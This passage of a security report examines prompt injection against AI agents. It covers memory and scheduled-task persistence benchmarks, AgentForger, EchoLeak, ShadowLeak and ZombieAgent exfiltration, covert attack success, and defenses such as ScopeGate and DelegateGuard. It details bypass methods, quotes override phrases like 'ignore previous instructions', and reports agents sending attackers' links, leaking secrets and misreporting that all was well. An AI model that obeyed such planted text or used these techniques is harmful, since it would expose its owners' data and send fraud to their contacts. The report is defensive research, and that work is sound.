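Stored data makes re-rooting easy. A request can change a memory, a file or a database and then finish. Later, a timer starts a background program, which reads the data and receives a new chain. Gallo's method for tracing causes follows explicit handoffs between steps, and there is no handoff here. The paper acknowledges that its proof that confused deputies cannot occur holds only if someone supplies causal attribution by other means for influence that travels through stored data.

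In the OpenClaw case, the email starts a chain of actions that is not authorized to create scheduled jobs and ends when the agent saves its note. The owner's request starts a second chain, which is authorized to create them. The attacker's address passes from the first chain to the second as data. Each time the timer fires, the owner's job starts a new chain. An auditor who traced any of these later runs back to its start would find the owner's job but not the email.

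The manager's job has the same weakness if the agent keeps notes. On Monday, the page could lead the agent to save a false "preference" about where to send summaries. Tuesday's run would start from the manager's instructions and the saved notes, including the false preference, even if the supplier had cleaned up the page overnight.

### The carryover benchmark

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models plant such instructions and later act on them. Most of the tests used Nanobot, a small open-source agent similar to OpenClaw. Nanobot loads a memory file into every session and is told to apply the preferences saved there as standing instructions, without confirmation. It also has a task file for scheduled work. Every 30 minutes, a timer sends the agent a fixed prompt to read the task file and carry out each entry "exactly as specified without asking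 for additional confirmation".

The benchmark has 12 personal-assistant scenarios, such as email, banking and travel booking, and 101 attack tasks. In 35 tasks the attack has to succeed in the session where the agent reads the hostile text. In 30 it has to plant an entry in the task file, and in 36 an entry in the memory file. The researchers scored two events separately:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr(\text{plant}) \times \Pr(\text{trigger} \mid \text{plant})$$

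After a successful plant, the test ran for five more rounds, each with a fresh agent and no new hostile text. The agent received only the wake-up prompt in the scheduled rounds, and an ordinary request on a related subject in the memory rounds. All the tools were simulated, so no real messages or payments went out.

The table gives percentages of all the tasks in each group.

| Model | Same-session attack succeeded | Scheduled task planted | Scheduled task fired, round 1 | Scheduled task fired, round 5 | Memory planted | Memory triggered, round 5 |
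|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 |
| GLM-5 | 34.3 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 57.1 | 93.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 41.7 |

The models differed widely in how often they accepted the planted task, but they nearly always carried it out once it was in the file. All 12 scheduled tasks that GLM-5 planted fired at least once, as did 25 of Qwen3's 28. GPT-5.4 planted only one task, which also fired.

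Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks do not measurably weaken over time. On three models, the attacks fired slightly less often by round 5, but by at most two tasks out of 30. Stability over five rounds is to be expected, because the files did not change, the researchers used the models' least random setting, and each scheduled round began from nearly the same input.

They also suggest that an attack that must succeed twice will generally do worse than one that must succeed once. This held for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not for Qwen3, where 83.3% of the scheduled attacks succeeded in at least one round, compared with 57.1% of the same-session attacks. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different tasks, but it gives no reason to assume that a second step protects every model.

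In one pair of trials, an attacker posing as a colleague sent the same email to agents running on two different models. The attacker claimed that a recent change of credentials had wiped an entry from the agent's task file, and asked the agent to restore it. The entry would make the agent write a weekly project update, add a "tracker" link, and send it to another colleague. GLM-5 listed the request as a medium-priority item in its inbox summary and added the entry. On its next scheduled run, it sent the colleague the attacker's link and then reported that all was well. GPT-5.4 refused to change the file and flagged the message for the user, on the grounds that the change would create an automated workflow "based only on an email instruction". Like the false payment order, this attack exploits the owner's name and steals nothing from the mailbox.

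GLM-5's results also provide some evidence that having a user present reduces the danger. In the memory tests, only 4 of its 9 planted entries triggered. In the logs, it often stopped at an unfamiliar outside address and consulted the user instead of proceeding, though it never identified the planted note as an attack. In scheduled runs, with no user present, that protection largely disappeared. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing user, which is plausible, but the wake-up prompt also forbids asking for confirmation, and the tests do not separate the two causes.

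The researchers then tried three defenses on three of the models, each of which added text to the context. General advice to treat stored instructions with caution cut GLM-5's planting of scheduled tasks from 40.0% to 3.3% and Claude's from 10.0% to zero, but Qwen3's rose slightly, from 93.3% to 96.7%. Next they gave the agents explicit permission to edit or challenge suspicious entries, but the agents did not amend or delete any entries in any of the five rounds. Finally, they marked both files as untrusted whenever the agent read them. This reduced planting, but Qwen3 still carried out 90% of the scheduled tasks it had planted. By then the hostile entry looks like any other item the agent wrote for itself, and a legitimate task file also contains many instructions the agent is supposed to follow.

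Results may differ on other software. When Xu and colleagues repeated the memory attacks on Hermes with four of the models, success fell from 52.8% to 27.8% for Qwen3 and from 8.3% to 2.8% for GPT-5.4. They did not repeat the scheduled attacks, because Hermes starts a separate sub-agent for each job and the attack texts would have needed changes. The success rates for memory attacks are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, since every follow-up request concerned a subject that made the planted note relevant. Scheduled tasks don't depend on a relevant request, because the timer starts them whatever the user is doing.

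*Zombie Agents*, an earlier study by Yang, He and colleagues (2026), shows how a web page can keep influencing an agent whose memory discards old material. When the memory held only recent text, the planted instruction led the agent to revisit the attacker's page, which renewed the instruction before it could expire. The instruction stayed in the context throughout more than 20 later rounds, while ordinary injections disappeared. When the memory was searchable, the attack stored about 240 copies of itself, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. Agents that kept raw histories obeyed the planted instruction about 77% of the time, while those that condensed their experience into lessons obeyed it about 3% to 15% of the time.

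The study tested only Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. Its searchable-memory test first exposed the agent to 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead it to the hostile page. Few people would visit one page that often by hand, but a scheduled job that reads the same page every morning would reach 300 visits in about ten months.

### AgentForger

An attacker who can create the scheduled job directly does not need to plant anything in an agent's memory. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* reports a flaw that made this possible in OpenAI's workspace agents. Zenity sells security products for AI agents, so it has an interest in publicizing such flaws, but its report documents the attack in detail.

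Users normally create a workspace agent by describing it to a builder, which is also an AI agent. The researchers found that a web link could contain the description, and that the builder started work as soon as a logged-in user opened the link. The victim needed access to workspace agents and at least one connected service, such as Outlook. No new consent screen appeared because the victim had already authorized that connection. The technique adapts cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a malicious link makes a person's browser send an unintended request under their login.

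In the demonstration, one click led the builder to create an agent, attach the victim's existing connections and set Outlook's approval setting to "Never ask". The builder then published the agent with overlapping schedules that ran it every five minutes. On each run, the agent checked the victim's inbox for messages from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them, and emailed back the results. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes what the researchers obtained, including a map of the organization's staff and projects and a database password from Slack. The agent also sent colleagues a link to a false login page from the victim's Teams account.

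This is an extreme form of re-rooting. The attacker's text created a scheduled job that belonged to the victim, and every later run started from that job with the victim's connections. Unlike a sleeper channel, which carries a delayed instruction, the job kept the attacker in contact by checking for new instructions every five minutes.

Zenity Labs says it reported the flaw on June 4, 2026, and that OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the problem by June 8. According to The Decoder, the fix removed the part of the link that carried the instructions. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw before then. Zenity Labs had also identified a second cause that this fix would not by itself remove, because the text given to the builder could change approval settings and schedules.

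## What do real incidents and tests show?

Security researchers have made real products read an attacker's text, open the owner's mail and send parts of it away. In controlled tests, some current models almost never follow the instructions in such text, while others follow them more than half the time. There is much less evidence of actual theft, because the best-known cases are demonstrations and the tests use simulated accounts.

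### A web page and a Gmail account

In 2023, ChatGPT users could install plugins, which let the model call outside services. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, combined two of them. WebPilot fetched web pages, and Zapier connected ChatGPT to other accounts, including Gmail. Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called the result the first working demonstration he had seen of an attack that took private data through ChatGPT's plugins. Rehberger did not publish the hostile text, but ChatGPT's output revealed the plan:

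1. WebPilot retrieved a page that contained Rehberger's instructions.
2. The model used Zapier to fetch the latest email from Gmail.
3. The model summarized the email in 20 words, encoded the summary and added it to the end of a web address.
4. WebPilot requested that address, which delivered the summary to the server there.

This is the same kind of mailbox leak as in the morning job, with the data leaving through the web tool. ChatGPT used the owner's authority to read mail and did not need permission to send email.

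Rehberger named the technique Cross Plugin Request Forgery, after the browser attack that AgentForger also adapts. In the browser version, the attacker's page normally cannot read the reply to the forged request, but a model can. *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, points out that operations that only read data are therefore also at risk, since ChatGPT had several ways to send that data to an attacker's server. The hostile text in that later demonstration also told the model that it did not need to ask the user to confirm each step.

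Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* reports that a fix followed the first attack. One possible remedy is to ask the user for approval. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, plugin developer Saif wrote that Zapier had users approve each request on Zapier's website, and complained that this made the product worse to use.

### Attacks that arrive by email

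EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using material it retrieves from a company's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found that one crafted email could make Copilot send out private data from its context without the victim clicking on anything.

Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack chained several bypasses of Microsoft's defenses, including one that evaded its classifier for injected prompts and another that got around its redaction of links. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finalized a patch in May, and the researchers published their report on June 11.

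Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate in that it worked against a product companies were using, but doesn't mean that anyone had stolen data from those companies. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes what attackers could have obtained and reports that Microsoft classified the vulnerability as critical.

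ShadowLeak, also from 2025, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which gathers material and writes reports. The attacker hid commands in an email's HTML, in white text on a white background or in microscopic type. The commands told the agent to add private data to a supplied link and then open it. OpenAI responded by limiting ChatGPT to opening "URLs exactly as provided", according to the researcher's summary quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

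*ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes how the researcher later got around this protection as well. A ban on altering addresses has a weakness in principle, because the agent can still choose which address to open. If an attacker supplies $k$ addresses, each choice can carry up to $\log_2 k$ bits. With 64 addresses, that is up to six bits per request, enough to identify any letter or digit. Radware also stresses how much the agent can reach through its connectors, and lists places people rarely read where text can be hidden, such as the end of a long thread, a disclaimer or a footer.

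These attacks used the owner's right to read mail. ShadowLeak and the plugin attack sent the data out through a web address, while AgentForger emailed its results to the attacker from the victim's account. The attacks show how particular products behaved when skilled researchers targeted them, but not how often an ordinary attempt would work.

### Attempted calls by 27 models

Several things have to happen before an owner loses anything. The agent must read the hostile text, the model must propose the harmful call, the program must execute it, and the call must reach something of value. The overall probability is a product:

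$$P(\text{loss}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{attempt} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{execute} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{loss} \mid \text{execute})$$

Researchers often use "attack success rate" for the second factor alone, or for the second and third together.

Mellafe Zuvic's paper audits agent frameworks and summarizes tests of 27 models from a companion manuscript by the same author. The planted text presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. A trial counted as a success for the attacker if the model issued the forbidden call or produced a marker string that proved it had followed the planted text. The tools ran in a sandbox that blocked any real transfer, so the tests measured attempts.

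Twelve cheaper models, of the kind a company might choose for large volumes of routine work, had a mean attempt rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for fifteen flagship models. The gap matters for scheduled jobs, such as writing the same short summary every morning, because users have an obvious reason to pick a cheap model for them.

Individual models varied widely around these means. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the action in every trial. Among the flagships, GLM-5.2 did so in 8.7% of trials and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, but other flagships had high rates. The paper gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups, and the author sorted the models by price and suitability for heavy use, without knowing which ones companies deploy. A buyer would learn more from a particular model's result than from either group's average.

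Wording also mattered for other models in the separate paired trials that included the GLM-4.7 result. Gemma 3 12B never attempted the action when the planted text was a crude request, but attempted it in 57.1% of trials when the text presented it as part of the task. For Mistral Large, the rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9%. In a simulated payment service, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air each attempted an unauthorized payout in 10 out of 10 trials when the request looked like a routine update to financial details. The false payment order in the morning job would look much the same. The paired trials all came from one author's collection of attacks and covered only single-turn scenarios.

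### Where the text appears

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, kept the hostile wording fixed and moved it around. They built three test environments, for coding, office workflows and general tool use, with 30 ordinary tasks and 24 attacker goals. The text could appear in 36 places, including web pages, reviews, emails, shared documents and chat messages. Scripts checked whether the attacker's goal had come about. The researchers counted only the runs in which the agent had read the text:

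$$\mathrm{ASR}(\ell) = \Pr(\text{attack succeeds} \mid \text{injection read}, \ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the location. This condition separates a model that resists an instruction from one that never encountered it.

In the tool-use tests, GPT-4o followed hostile text on a web page or in a review in 55% to 64% of runs, depending on the kind of goal. The same text in the body of an email worked in 19% to 36% of runs. Text at the end of a page or document succeeded more often than text at the start (51.2% compared with 39.5%). For an agent built on GPT-4o, hostile text would therefore be more dangerous on the supplier's web page than in the manager's inbox. This ranking does not hold for every model, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to text in shared documents and calendar entries.

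The workflow tests measured two of the harms from the morning job separately. One attacker goal was to make the agent copy a phishing notice, with a link to a false login page, into a team summary and a wiki page. GPT-5.4 did this in 23% of runs when the text came from a comment on GitHub, the code-hosting service, and in 17% when it came from the chat service Slack. Another goal was to make the agent post the results of a database query to an attacker's channel, which is the kind of data theft that the lethal trifecta describes. GPT-5.4 never did this, wherever the attacker's text was placed.

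Results differed greatly between models across all locations. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded after the agent read the text. The researchers tested GPT-4o only on tool use.

| Model | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
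| Grok 4.6 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 21.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 65.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 43.6 |

Guo and colleagues describe GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models as "near-immune", which is fair for the one fixed text they tested, but a real attacker can keep rewriting the text. The researchers also trained a small model to write attacks against GPT-4o, rewarding it when they worked, and then tried its attacks on GPT-5.4 without further training. They succeeded in 33.3% of 30 new cases. Three standard attack templates failed every time, even in the same locations, so the gain came from the wording. The successful text imitated the start of a new message from the user, added the attacker's request as a preliminary step and then restated the user's task. The researchers did not report the same test on GPT-5.6 or the Claude models.

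In the coding tests, attacks succeeded in 23.8% of runs when the user requested a single task, but in only 10.7% when the request combined four or five. The morning job has one short task. When attacks failed in the tool-use tests, the agent usually did not report them. GPT-5.4 ignored the hostile text in 66.8% of failed attacks and openly rejected it in 33.2%, while GPT-4o rejected it in only 0.7%. An owner who relied on the agent to report suspicious pages would therefore miss most of the failed attempts.

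### What the user notices

Successful attacks can go unmentioned too. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, divided the attack success rate into two parts. A covert success is one in which the agent carries out the attacker's task and its final reply gives no sign of it. In an overt success, the reply discloses the action or its effects, so the user has a chance to notice:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \text{covert success rate} + \text{overt success rate}$$

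Another model, GPT-4o, classified each final reply. The researchers found that its labels agreed well with those from a second model and from humans.

They first looked at 2,087 successful runs of existing attacks. In about 68% of the covert cases, the agent went back to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's. In about 71% of the overt cases, it stopped right after the attacker's task. The likely reason for the difference is that an agent's final reply tends to describe whatever it did last. An attacker can exploit this by telling the agent to return to its original work. The researchers designed an attack that does so while posing as a follow-up from the user.

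They tested it on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office accounts, using 949 pairs of user and attacker tasks. The runs shown here used four older models with no added defenses.

| Model | Attack succeeded (%) | Succeeded covertly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 | 23.8 |

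An earlier attack called ChatInject succeeded almost as often on Llama 3.3 70B, at 32.1%, but only 2.6% of runs were covert. Users' chances of noticing an attack can therefore differ greatly even when success rates are similar. Defenses reduced the number of successful attacks but did not make the remaining ones easier to notice. A filter that blocked suspicious text cut the new attack's success rate on Qwen3 from 55.4% to 12.4%, and well over half of the remaining successes were covert.

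Lee and colleagues assume that somebody reads the final reply. In a scheduled job, the manager may never read it, in which case even an overt success goes unnoticed. A covert success, however, is hidden only in the reply. The program's log would still contain the tool call, and a message sent from the manager's account would normally appear in her sent mail.

### Hostile text on the public web

The experiments use text that researchers planted. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) tried to measure how often an agent would meet such text on an ordinary page. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". They checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or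 roughly eight pages in every million. Two further data sources raised the total to 15,387 injections.

Only 13 of the injections were meant to obtain data, nine by asking for the system's standing instructions and four by asking for secrets. The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce garbage. A further 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 to expose automated visitors, and 1,521 to manipulate reputations, for example by demanding a positive review. Some injections belonged to more than one group.

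Site operators had written 80.6% of the injections in the main crawl, and visitors had written 1.8%, in comments or similar text. In the morning job, an injection is therefore more likely to come from the supplier itself than from a customer's review. The injections also tended to stay in place. Of the pages for which the researchers found a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then.

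The survey gives a lower limit because it would miss text without the usual phrases, text in other languages, pages behind a login, and sites that show hostile text only to AI agents. The first gap is probably the most serious. A search for "ignore previous instructions" finds crude attacks, but the more persuasive texts in Mellafe Zuvic's trials presented the harmful action as part of the job and didn't need such a phrase. Khodayari and colleagues also cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

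The researchers tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarize four versions of each page, for 5,200 trials in all. The models followed the injected instruction 3.9% of the time when given plain text (8.0% for the smallest models) and 1.1% of the time when given the page's HTML code. Much of the hostile text was invisible to human visitors. A model can tell from the HTML that this text was hidden, but in plain text it looks like the rest of the page. A tool like `fetch_page` may well convert pages to plain text, since that is shorter and cheaper to process.

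Part of the apparent improvement with HTML came from failed trials. About a fifth of the HTML trials ended in errors and produced no usable summary, mostly because the page was too long for the model. In six trials, a model identified the injection as an attack but still followed it. Because none of the models had tools, the trials could show whether a page changed a summary but not whether it could cause a model to send an email.

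### Comparing the attack rates

The studies use similar words for different events.

| Study | Attack text | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Mellafe Zuvic, 27-model sweep | An action presented as part of the user's task | The model attempts the action, which the sandbox blocks |
| Guo and colleagues, comparison of models | One fixed text that the agent has read | The attacker's goal comes about in a test environment |
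| Lee and colleagues | Five styles of attack | The agent carries out the attacker's task with simulated tools |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Text found on public web pages | The model follows the instruction when asked for a summary |

The same model can perform very differently across tests. A preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of zero in the 27-model sweep, but in the tests by Guo and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most susceptible model in both coding and workflow, at 67.0% and 65.3%. GPT-4o mini attempted the forbidden action in every trial of the sweep, but its rate on AgentDojo ranged from 3.5% to 38.5%, depending on the style of attack.

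It is therefore safe to compare rates only within a single study, where the models faced the same text and the same test of success. Even there, a rate depends on the mix of attacks. Multiplying the 60.3% attempt rate by the frequency of injections on the web would not give the risk of a daily job, because the sweep used carefully worded attacks and the survey found mostly crude ones. None of the four studies measured real losses, so the last factor in the product remains unknown.

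### Leaks with no attacker

In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested agents with no attacker present. They gave the agents ordinary tasks involving several tools, such as files, databases, a browser and a command line, and planted fake passwords and access keys in the material. They searched the agents' later tool calls for exact copies of those strings. They ran five models on 147 tasks, in several variants, for a total of 3,615 runs.

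The researchers' main measure covers tasks that asked for something new, such as a summary, report or script, which the agent could have produced without including a password. If a secret appeared in the output, they call it a policy violation. The measure leaves out tasks that required the agent to copy everything, because completing them meant copying the secrets too. The table also gives the share of runs in which the agent did the work it was asked to do. This second column includes the copying tasks, so it covers a slightly different set of runs.

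| Model | Policy violations (%) | Work completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.5 | 71.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41.3 | 92.2 |

MiniMax-M2.7 completed the most work and also leaked the most, so being good at the task did not prevent leaks. These percentages are not comparable with the attack rates, because nobody was trying to cause the leaks. They also don't measure losses, since a leak here means that a secret crossed from one tool or location to another, often into a local file. The researchers did not test email.

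The path the data took mattered more than the model. When agents copied information from a browser into a file or database, secrets went along in 66.7% to 92.3% of runs, depending on the model, though these figures include the tasks that required copying. Li and colleagues suggest this happened because a web page arrives as one block of text, whereas an agent can leave out a single column of a database. GPT-5.4 included a secret in only 1 of 39 runs when it wrote a document based on files, and in no runs when it worked near secrets unrelated to its task.

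The accidental leak in the morning job resembles these last two cases more than the browser case, because the agent added something from its notes to a summary. But the low rates are only limited reassurance, because the agent revealed the possible office closure in its own words, which a search for exact strings would have missed. When Li and colleagues had another model review 150 runs in which their search had found nothing, it judged that the agent had disclosed something sensitive in 8.0% of them, though none contained a complete copy of a planted secret.

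Detailed instructions helped some models much more than others. Rules with examples of safe output cut GPT-5.4's policy violations from 13.9% to 0.3%. With the same rules, MiniMax-M2.7 still leaked information in 26.9% of runs across all tasks, down from 50.9%. A general reminder about privacy had little effect.

The researchers also tried a safeguard outside the model, which tracked the planted secrets and blocked attempts to write them elsewhere. In a small pilot of 39 pairs of runs on the browser path, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it reduced the share of runs that leaked from 79.5% to 51.3%, with no clear change in how often the agent finished its work. Li and colleagues argue that permissions on individual tools could not have prevented these leaks, because the agent needed permission both to read and to write to do its job.

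## Would narrower permissions stop it?

Narrower permissions would stop only some of the harms in the morning job. They work well when an attacker needs a permission that the job doesn't, such as searching the mailbox or emailing a new recipient. They do much less to stop a false payment order or a private detail in an email to the manager's colleague, because the job needs permission to send text to that colleague.

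### Tools, credentials and calls

Permissions can limit an agent at three levels. The agent program controls which tools the model can call. The credential behind a tool determines which operations the mail server or another outside service will accept. Per-call authorization determines whether a particular call may run with the values the model has chosen.

The manager could narrow permissions at the tool level by keeping her mail connection but hiding `search_mail` from the model. If the model tried to call it anyway, the program would have no tool to run.

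Gmail shows how far a credential can be narrowed. An app that uses someone's Gmail account requests scopes, named permissions that the user approves. Google describes the main scopes for reading and sending as follows.

| Scope | Read mail | Send mail |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | Yes | No |
| `gmail.send` | No | Yes |
| `gmail.compose` | Drafts only | Yes |
| `gmail.modify` | Yes | Yes |

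The morning job needs only the `gmail.send` scope. With that scope alone, Google's server would refuse any mailbox search the model attempted, so the mailbox leak would fail even if `search_mail` were still on the tool list.

Some products make it difficult to grant narrow permissions. In *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a thread on the forum of the automation service n8n, a user wanted read-only access but found that sign-in failed unless they granted full permission. Another user explained that n8n's built-in Gmail connection adds the `gmail.modify` and `gmail.compose` permissions, and suggested a custom credential instead. This is only one thread, and n8n may have changed the connection since.

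Even `gmail.send` lets an app email anyone, since none of Google's scope descriptions includes a limit on recipients. Google's *Restricted Scopes*, a list of the scopes that need the strictest review, includes `gmail.readonly`, `gmail.modify` and `gmail.compose` but not `gmail.send`. This makes sense if the main worry is access to private data, but the stranger's message needs only permission to send. A mail credential also doesn't restrict `fetch_page`.

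### What agent frameworks check by default

Mellafe Zuvic checked whether popular software for building agents authorizes each call by default. The audit covered specific versions of the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. None of these products had a default check that examines the actual argument values before a call takes effect, gives the same answer every time, and refuses the call if anything goes wrong.

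LangChain looks up the tool by the name the model supplied, usually checks that the arguments have the right format, and runs it. Developers can attach callbacks, functions that run at set points, but these observe the call and cannot reliably block it. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then passes it the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, the model receives an error message, but the program raises no security alert. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer list the permitted actions and use a key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and other values that the model chose.

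To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared tool call that would change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call against a simulated payment service. LlamaIndex did the same in a companion test.

The audit doesn't show that these products are defective. Mellafe Zuvic reports no specific vulnerability in them and did not examine the internals of Stripe's remote server. Developers can add human approval or their own checks. A general-purpose library can't come with the rule that the manager's colleague is the only proper recipient, so somebody has to add it. But a developer who connects a mail tool without such a rule will probably get an agent that emails any well-formed address the model generates.

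### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a short program that runs between the model and the tools. It takes a proposed call, some trusted context and a policy written by the operator, and it allows or denies the call without consulting a model. Its stages run in this order:

1. Scope: ScopeGate denies the call if the policy doesn't list the tool.
2. Authorization: for each argument that the policy restricts, the value must be on a list of permitted values.
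3. Money: for a payment or refund, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Idempotency: if the policy requires protection against repeated actions, the trusted context must contain an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognize the same operation if it arrives twice.
5. Default deny: ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every check, and it treats any error during checking as a denial.

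The authorization stage provides what the frameworks lacked. Let $x_k$ be the value that the model proposes for argument $k$, and let $A_k$ be the set of values that the policy permits. The call passes this stage if

$$x_k \in A_k \quad \text{for every restricted argument } k$$

A hostile page can change $x_k$ but not $A_k$, if the policy takes nothing from the model. Mellafe Zuvic applies this condition strictly and rules out even entries that came from a model indirectly or before the session began. If the morning job built its recipient list from the agent's saved notes, a false preference saved on Monday could add a permitted recipient on Tuesday.

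ScopeGate denied all 48 calls in a fixed set of attempted bypasses. These calls included account names with altered capitals, invisible characters or look-alike letters, arguments of the wrong type, and strange amounts. An earlier prototype had failed on one such amount, NaN ("not a number"). It rejected amounts greater than the ceiling, but ordinary comparisons such as "greater than" are false for NaN, so NaN got through. The current version accepts only amounts within the permitted range, which excludes NaN.

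In an adaptive test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason for each denial. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. Of the remaining rounds, nine produced malformed calls and two produced harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test, ScopeGate denied none of 10 legitimate calls.

One author designed both the defense and the tests, and the payments were simulated. The samples were also small. Zero errors in 10 legitimate calls is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 26% (a one-sided 95% bound), even if those calls were a random sample of real work. The attack results are less surprising than they look, because a program that looks up an account in a list should refuse any account that isn't there. The tests are therefore mostly useful for finding bugs like the one with NaN. They are weak evidence of how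 hard it would be to write a good policy for a real business, since the payment tests permitted only one account.

### Restricting the morning job

For the morning job, a ScopeGate policy could limit `fetch_page` to the supplier's page and `send_mail` to the colleague. The table compares this policy with the two broader restrictions, each applied alone.

| Harm | Hide `search_mail` | Limit the credential to `gmail.send` | Fix the page and recipient |
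|---|---|---|---|
| Altered summary sent to a stranger | Possible | Possible | Stopped |
| Private mail sent to a stranger | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Private mail sent to the colleague | Stopped | Stopped | Possible |
| False payment order sent to the colleague | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Private note revealed to the colleague | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Even all three restrictions together would leave the last two harms possible.

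The fixed values work only if the policy covers every argument that can send data somewhere. ScopeGate checks only the arguments that the policy restricts. If the mail tool accepts a `bcc` field and the policy restricts only `to`, the agent can send a hidden copy to anyone. Similarly, a rule that allowed any URL on the supplier's website would let the agent pass private text to a hostile supplier by putting it in the URL.

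The manager can't limit the email's body to a list of permitted values in the same way, because the list would have to include tomorrow's summary before the supplier had published the news.

### DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, tie an agent's authority to the purpose of its task and to the kinds of data it may move. A trusted part of the program converts the user's request into a grant:

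$$G = \langle h, p, L, O, S, d, r \rangle$$

Here $h$ is the agent that holds the grant, $p$ is the purpose, $L$ is the set of labels on data that the agent may carry, $O$ is the set of operations, and $S$ is the set of destinations. The number $d$ limits how far the agent can delegate its authority, and $r$ records whether someone has revoked the grant.

Before each action, a monitor outside the model checks that the agent holds the grant and that the purpose, labels, operation and destination all fall within it. The monitor also checks that nobody has revoked the grant or any earlier grant it came from. When one agent delegates to another, the new grant can be narrower than the old one but not wider.

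The manager's grant could allow data labeled "public web page" to go to her colleague. Private mail would have a different label, so the monitor would block it even if it were addressed to the colleague. A list of permitted recipients can't distinguish public web pages from private mail.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows, such as sorting email and summarizing a contract. They planted hostile text in three kinds of places and attempted three kinds of violation: sending data to an outsider, giving another agent too much authority, and acting after the user had canceled the task. They paired the resulting 45 attacks with 45 legitimate actions. DelegateGuard blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate action. They present the result as a check that the program follows its specification, since every attack broke a stated rule.

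In a harder test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B had multi-turn conversations. When the monitor refused an action, it gave the model a reason and let it try again. Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in nine with it. All 45 legitimate runs finished. All nine leaks with the monitor occurred in the code-review workflow, where the agent's normal job is to post a comment that outsiders can read.

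The paper proves that a monitor cannot prevent such leaks if it ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends. If the monitor allows a harmless comment, it must also allow one containing a secret, because the two can have the same author, purpose, operation, declared labels and destination. The paper applies this argument only to leaks, but the argument also covers the false payment order, because an honest summary and a forged instruction can match in everything except the body.

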